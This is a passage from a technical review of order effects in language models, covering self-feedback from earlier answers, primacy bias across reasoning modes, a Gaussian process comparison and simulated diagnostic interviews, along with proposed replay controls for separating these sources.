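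The problem grows with the length of the conversation. If the model always counts its latest answer at half strength, the gap between the answers at turn $t$ follows

$$g_{t+1}=2+\tfrac12\,g_t$$

and rises from 2 to 3 to 3.5, approaching 4. By then, half of the gap is in the belief value, although the only order bias in the model is still in its readout. The researcher therefore has to specify the turn as well as the layer and token of the cut point, and check what the model had already written by then.

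### Do models rely on their earlier answers?

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then gave it advice from a second, fictitious model with a stated accuracy and asked it to choose again. The second prompt either showed Gemma's first answer or hid it by replacing its letter with "xx". Gemma changed its choice in 32.5% of cases when the answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When the answer was visible and the advice agreed with it or was blank, Gemma never changed its choice.

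Gemma had produced its first answer from the same question, so showing it again added no information about the city, but it still had a large influence. That influence may not have involved a belief about the city, because a readout that tends to repeat a visible letter would give the same result. Swapping the letters of the two options in the second prompt would help separate these explanations.

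Similar problems occur in ordinary conversations. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to classify 150 conversations and found that models relied too heavily on their earlier replies in about 14% of turns. In one case, a false statement about a novel persisted across several turns. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) expresses the problem as an inequality,

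$$P(\text{correct}\mid U_t,A_{t-1})<P(\text{correct}\mid U_t)$$

where $U_t$ is everything the user has said up to turn $t$ and $A_{t-1}$ is everything the model has replied. The inequality describes an average, and earlier text can also help, as when models wrote down their counts of coin tosses and then weighed the evidence almost correctly.

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models the same coin flips either together in one fresh prompt or one at a time in a conversation. The smallest models' estimates differed most between the two formats. In another task, the models judged personal disputes from an online forum. Models that replied to the person telling the story sided with that person more than models that only read the same evidence. The coin-flip comparison changes the prompt's layout as well as adding the model's replies, so we can't attribute the whole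 difference to the replies.

### Does reasoning in writing reduce order effects?

The position test in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* puts one result supporting a biological hypothesis at position 1, 4, 7 or 10 among nine neutral results. It also compares models with and without written reasoning.

The researchers measured changes of belief in decibans (dB), a logarithmic unit for ratios of odds:

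$$\text{change in dB}=10\log_{10}\frac{\text{odds after}}{\text{odds before}}$$

An increase of one deciban (0.23 nats) multiplies the odds by 1.26, and an increase of ten decibans multiplies them by ten. The first-position bias is the belief when the supporting result comes first, minus the average belief when it comes in each of the other three positions.

| Model | First-position bias (dB) | 95% interval |
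|---|---|---|
| Ibis0, classifier | +1.01 | 0.82 to 1.22 |
| Qwen3, no reasoning | +0.69 | 0.21 to 1.18 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | +0.20 | 0.11 to 0.30 |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | +0.18 | 0.10 to 0.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.03 | −0.29 to 0.23 |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.21 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | −0.37 to −0.18 |

The three Ibis0 models are versions of Qwen3 that the researchers trained to give accurate probabilities. All the effects are small. Even the classifier's bias would only move a probability from 50% to 56%.

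Adding a reasoning trace lowered the bias by 0.49 dB in Qwen3 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.96 dB) and by 0.45 dB in Ibis0 (0.36 to 0.54 dB). The Qwen3 comparison is more informative about where the bias arises because it uses the same network in both modes. The hidden states over the evidence should be nearly the same with and without reasoning, so the reduction must come from what happens after the model reads the evidence. However, the Qwen3 interval barely excludes zero. The Ibis0 interval is much narrower, but its two versions were trained separately, which may have changed how they encode the evidence.

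Reasoning also didn't make Ibis0 less sensitive to order. It changed the model's bias from +0.18 dB to −0.27 dB, which is slightly larger and in the opposite direction, so the result is better described as a shift away from primacy than as a general reduction in order effects.

One possible reason for the shift is that the trace repeats the evidence. In an example from the paper, the model discusses several of the results by number before it gives a probability of 20%, so its own summary is closer to the answer in the text than any of the original results. This summary is part of the readout if we put the cut point at the end of the evidence, but it has already contributed to the belief value if we put the cut point just before the final number.

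The classifier has a large bias, so putting a probability into words can't be the only source of the effect. But this doesn't show that writing the probability reduces the bias, because the classifier was trained with a different objective from the other Ibis0 models.

Reasoning also improved how Qwen3 combined conflicting evidence. The researchers paired a supporting result with an artificial opposing result of equal size, and averaged the model's beliefs over both orders of the pair. The effect of the pair should equal the sum of the two separate effects. It differed from that sum by 7.54 dB without reasoning and by 2.87 dB with it, so reasoning reduced errors that averaging over order had not removed.

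### Comparing a language model with a Gaussian process

Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, compared a language model with a method whose final estimate cannot depend on order. A Gaussian process estimates an unknown function from a few of its points. It relies on a kernel, a formula for how closely the function's values at two inputs should agree. After observing the values $y$ at $n$ inputs, it predicts the value at a new input $x$ as

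$$\mu(x)=k_x^{\top}(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}y$$

Here $K$ contains the kernel values for every pair of observed inputs, $k_x$ contains the values between $x$ and each observed input, and $\sigma^2$ allows for noise. Listing the points in another order rearranges $K$, $k_x$ and $y$ in the same way, so the prediction and the estimate of its uncertainty stay the same.

Lei and Cooper revealed 20 points of a function one at a time, with the most informative points first, the least informative first, or in random order. After each point, they asked the language model for the function's value at 41 inputs and measured its confidence by the probability of the tokens in its answers. They ran each order 60 times. The Gaussian process became steadily more certain and ended in the same state every time. The language model's confidence fell and then recovered, and it reached its minimum earlier when the most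 informative points came first. Its final predictions still depended on the order.

Only differences between the final predictions show an order effect, because at earlier steps the orders had revealed different points. The model's earlier answers couldn't influence these predictions, since Lei and Cooper asked for each value in a separate call that didn't include those answers.

Their interpretation of the dip in confidence goes beyond the data. They define "belief" as observable predictive behaviour, but conclude that the dip indicates "internal belief revision". They argue that the evidence alone can't explain a loss of confidence, because a new point can only rule out functions, never add any. However, ruling out the most probable function can reasonably make someone less certain. Suppose a straight line has a probability of 90% and each of ten curves has a probability of 1%. If the next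 point lies off the line but fits all ten curves, each curve now has a probability of 10%. Fewer functions remain, but the probability of the best candidate has fallen from 90% to 10%. The Gaussian process in this study couldn't show this effect because its kernel was fixed, so its uncertainty depended only on where the points were, not on their values.

The dip could come from a sensible change of belief, a faulty one, or a change in how the model turns its estimate into digits. The experiment recorded only the answers and their token probabilities, which aren't enough to distinguish these possibilities.

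Another of Lei and Cooper's experiments did involve feedback, because the model had to give all the requested values in one reply and each value depended on those it had already written. The resulting curves were more coherent than those from separate calls, but they agreed less well with the observed points and the stated type of function. Lei and Cooper attribute this to errors that spread from one value to the next.

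### When the first item determines what the model asks next

A model that gathers its own evidence has a third source of order effects, because the evidence it finds first can affect what it looks for next. *CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) had models act as doctors interviewing a simulated patient with one to four conditions. Each consultation opened with a complaint caused by one of the conditions, and the model could then ask up to 20 questions before naming all of them.

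To test whether the opening had a lasting influence, the researchers selected 54 cases in which another condition was as severe as the one behind the opening complaint. Four open models played the doctor. After each question, a fresh call to the same model used the transcript so far to list the diagnoses the transcript supported. This call was not given the doctor's hypotheses, and its lists didn't enter the consultation.

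The fresh call still named the opening diagnosis more often than the equally severe one, by 8 percentage points after the opening complaint alone and by 16 points when the doctor stopped asking. The opening diagnosis first appeared after a median of four questions, and the other after eleven. The other diagnosis had not appeared by the time the doctor stopped in 46% of consultations, compared with 31% for the opening diagnosis. Kesmen and colleagues conclude that the gap widened because the doctor's questions had collected evidence about the opening diagnosis.

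This is plausible, but the 95% intervals for the two gaps are 3 to 13 points and 2 to 29 points, so it is uncertain how much the gap grew. In the fresh call, the model also read the opening complaint first, and the doctor's questions could reveal which disease the doctor suspected. Some of the 16 points may therefore come from an ordinary order effect in the fresh call.

Another of their experiments shows more clearly that a model's questions can miss important evidence. GPT-5.6 chose questions from a fixed menu for patients with one or two respiratory diseases. The researchers then gave the answers to a simple statistical classifier, which has a separate input for each question and so isn't affected by the order of the answers. For patients with two diseases, the classifier identified exactly the right pair in 78.6% of cases when given the full record, but in only 45.8% when given the answers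 GPT-5.6 had collected. It reached 73.2% with answers collected by a decision tree, which asked fewer questions. Poor questions weren't the only problem, since GPT-5.6 found the right pair in only 26.2% of cases even with the full record.

To isolate the influence of the opening, Kesmen and colleagues ran each of 195 patients through two consultations, with the opening taken from a different disease each time. GPT-5.6 named the disease behind the opening in 65% of consultations and the other disease in 32%. Since the patient's record was the same both times, the opening caused this difference. It could have changed which questions GPT-5.6 asked or how it interpreted the answers. If the questions differed, the two consultations contained different evidence, and even an ideal doctor might have reached different diagnoses.

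*Ask WhAI* (Moore, Kim and colleagues, 2025) varied the order in which a child with sudden obsessive behaviour saw a neurologist, a psychiatrist and a rheumatologist. GPT-4o played these specialists and a paediatrician over 16 consultations. The study ran each of the six possible orders three times and scored from 0 to 10 how strongly each doctor believed that an infection had triggered the illness. The rheumatologist's belief was stronger after the patient had seen the neurologist than after the psychiatrist. A first visit to the rheumatologist significantly raised the paediatrician's belief, while first visits to the other two specialists did not.

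These differences could come from any of the three sources. Test results entered the patient's record only after a doctor ordered the test, so the order of the specialists could change the evidence. Each doctor also read the earlier doctors' notes, and might have interpreted the same record differently depending on what came first.

The measured belief also depended on the question. In one scenario, when asked directly at the third consultation, the paediatrician was "skeptical" of an infectious cause. When the researchers instead asked first for a list of possible diagnoses at that consultation, the paediatrician's leading diagnosis was a syndrome that infections can trigger.

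### Replaying a fixed transcript

An experimenter can separate these sources by fixing the evidence. The model first conducts its own consultations, starting from different openings. The experimenter then presents the findings from one consultation in several orders, without letting the model ask questions. If the diagnoses differed between the original consultations but agree in all the replays, the model's choice of questions probably caused the difference. If the replayed diagnoses still change with the order, the choice of questions can't be the only cause.

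The replay should have one version with the model's earlier answers and one without. In the version with answers, the model has to answer afresh at each turn, because its answers may depend on the order of the evidence. A third version swaps the answers between orders, so the model reads the evidence in one order with the answers it gave in the other. In the two-turn example, the three versions would give these gaps at the second turn, where each gap is the positive-first value minus the negative-first value.

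| Earlier answer in the prompt | Gap in belief value | Gap in answer |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 1 | 3 |
| None | 0 | 2 |
| From the other order | −1 | 1 |

Removing the earlier answer reduces the gap from 3 to 2, so feedback contributes 1 and the readout at the second turn contributes the other 2. Exchanging the answers changes the gap by another 1. The exchange is a useful check because it keeps the prompt's length and layout, whereas removing the answers changes both. Kumaran and colleagues limited that problem in another way, by replacing the answers with a neutral marker.

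Kesmen and colleagues ran part of this control. They gave GPT-5.6 the answers it had collected about the respiratory patients as a plain list in a fresh call. The share of exactly correct diagnoses fell by three to four points, so there was no sign that the conversation had harmed its judgment. But GPT-5.6's turns in that conversation had contained only the codes of its questions, with no diagnoses that could influence it later. The researchers also didn't change the order of the answers.

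Before reordering a transcript, it is safer to rewrite each exchange as a separate statement of the finding, because a question such as "Does the pain get worse when you cough?" suggests a diagnosis, and a reply may refer to something the patient said earlier. In the simulation with several specialists, the equivalent would be to give every doctor all the test results from the start, and then vary the order with and without the earlier doctors' notes.

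The same exchange works for written reasoning. The experimenter takes the reasoning the model wrote after seeing the evidence in one order, places it after the evidence in the other order, and lets the model give its final answer. If the answer follows the inserted reasoning, most of the order effect passes through what the model wrote. If it follows the order of the evidence in the prompt, the model is still relying on the original text or its hidden states. Deleting the reasoning is a weaker test because it also removes useful intermediate results, such as written counts.
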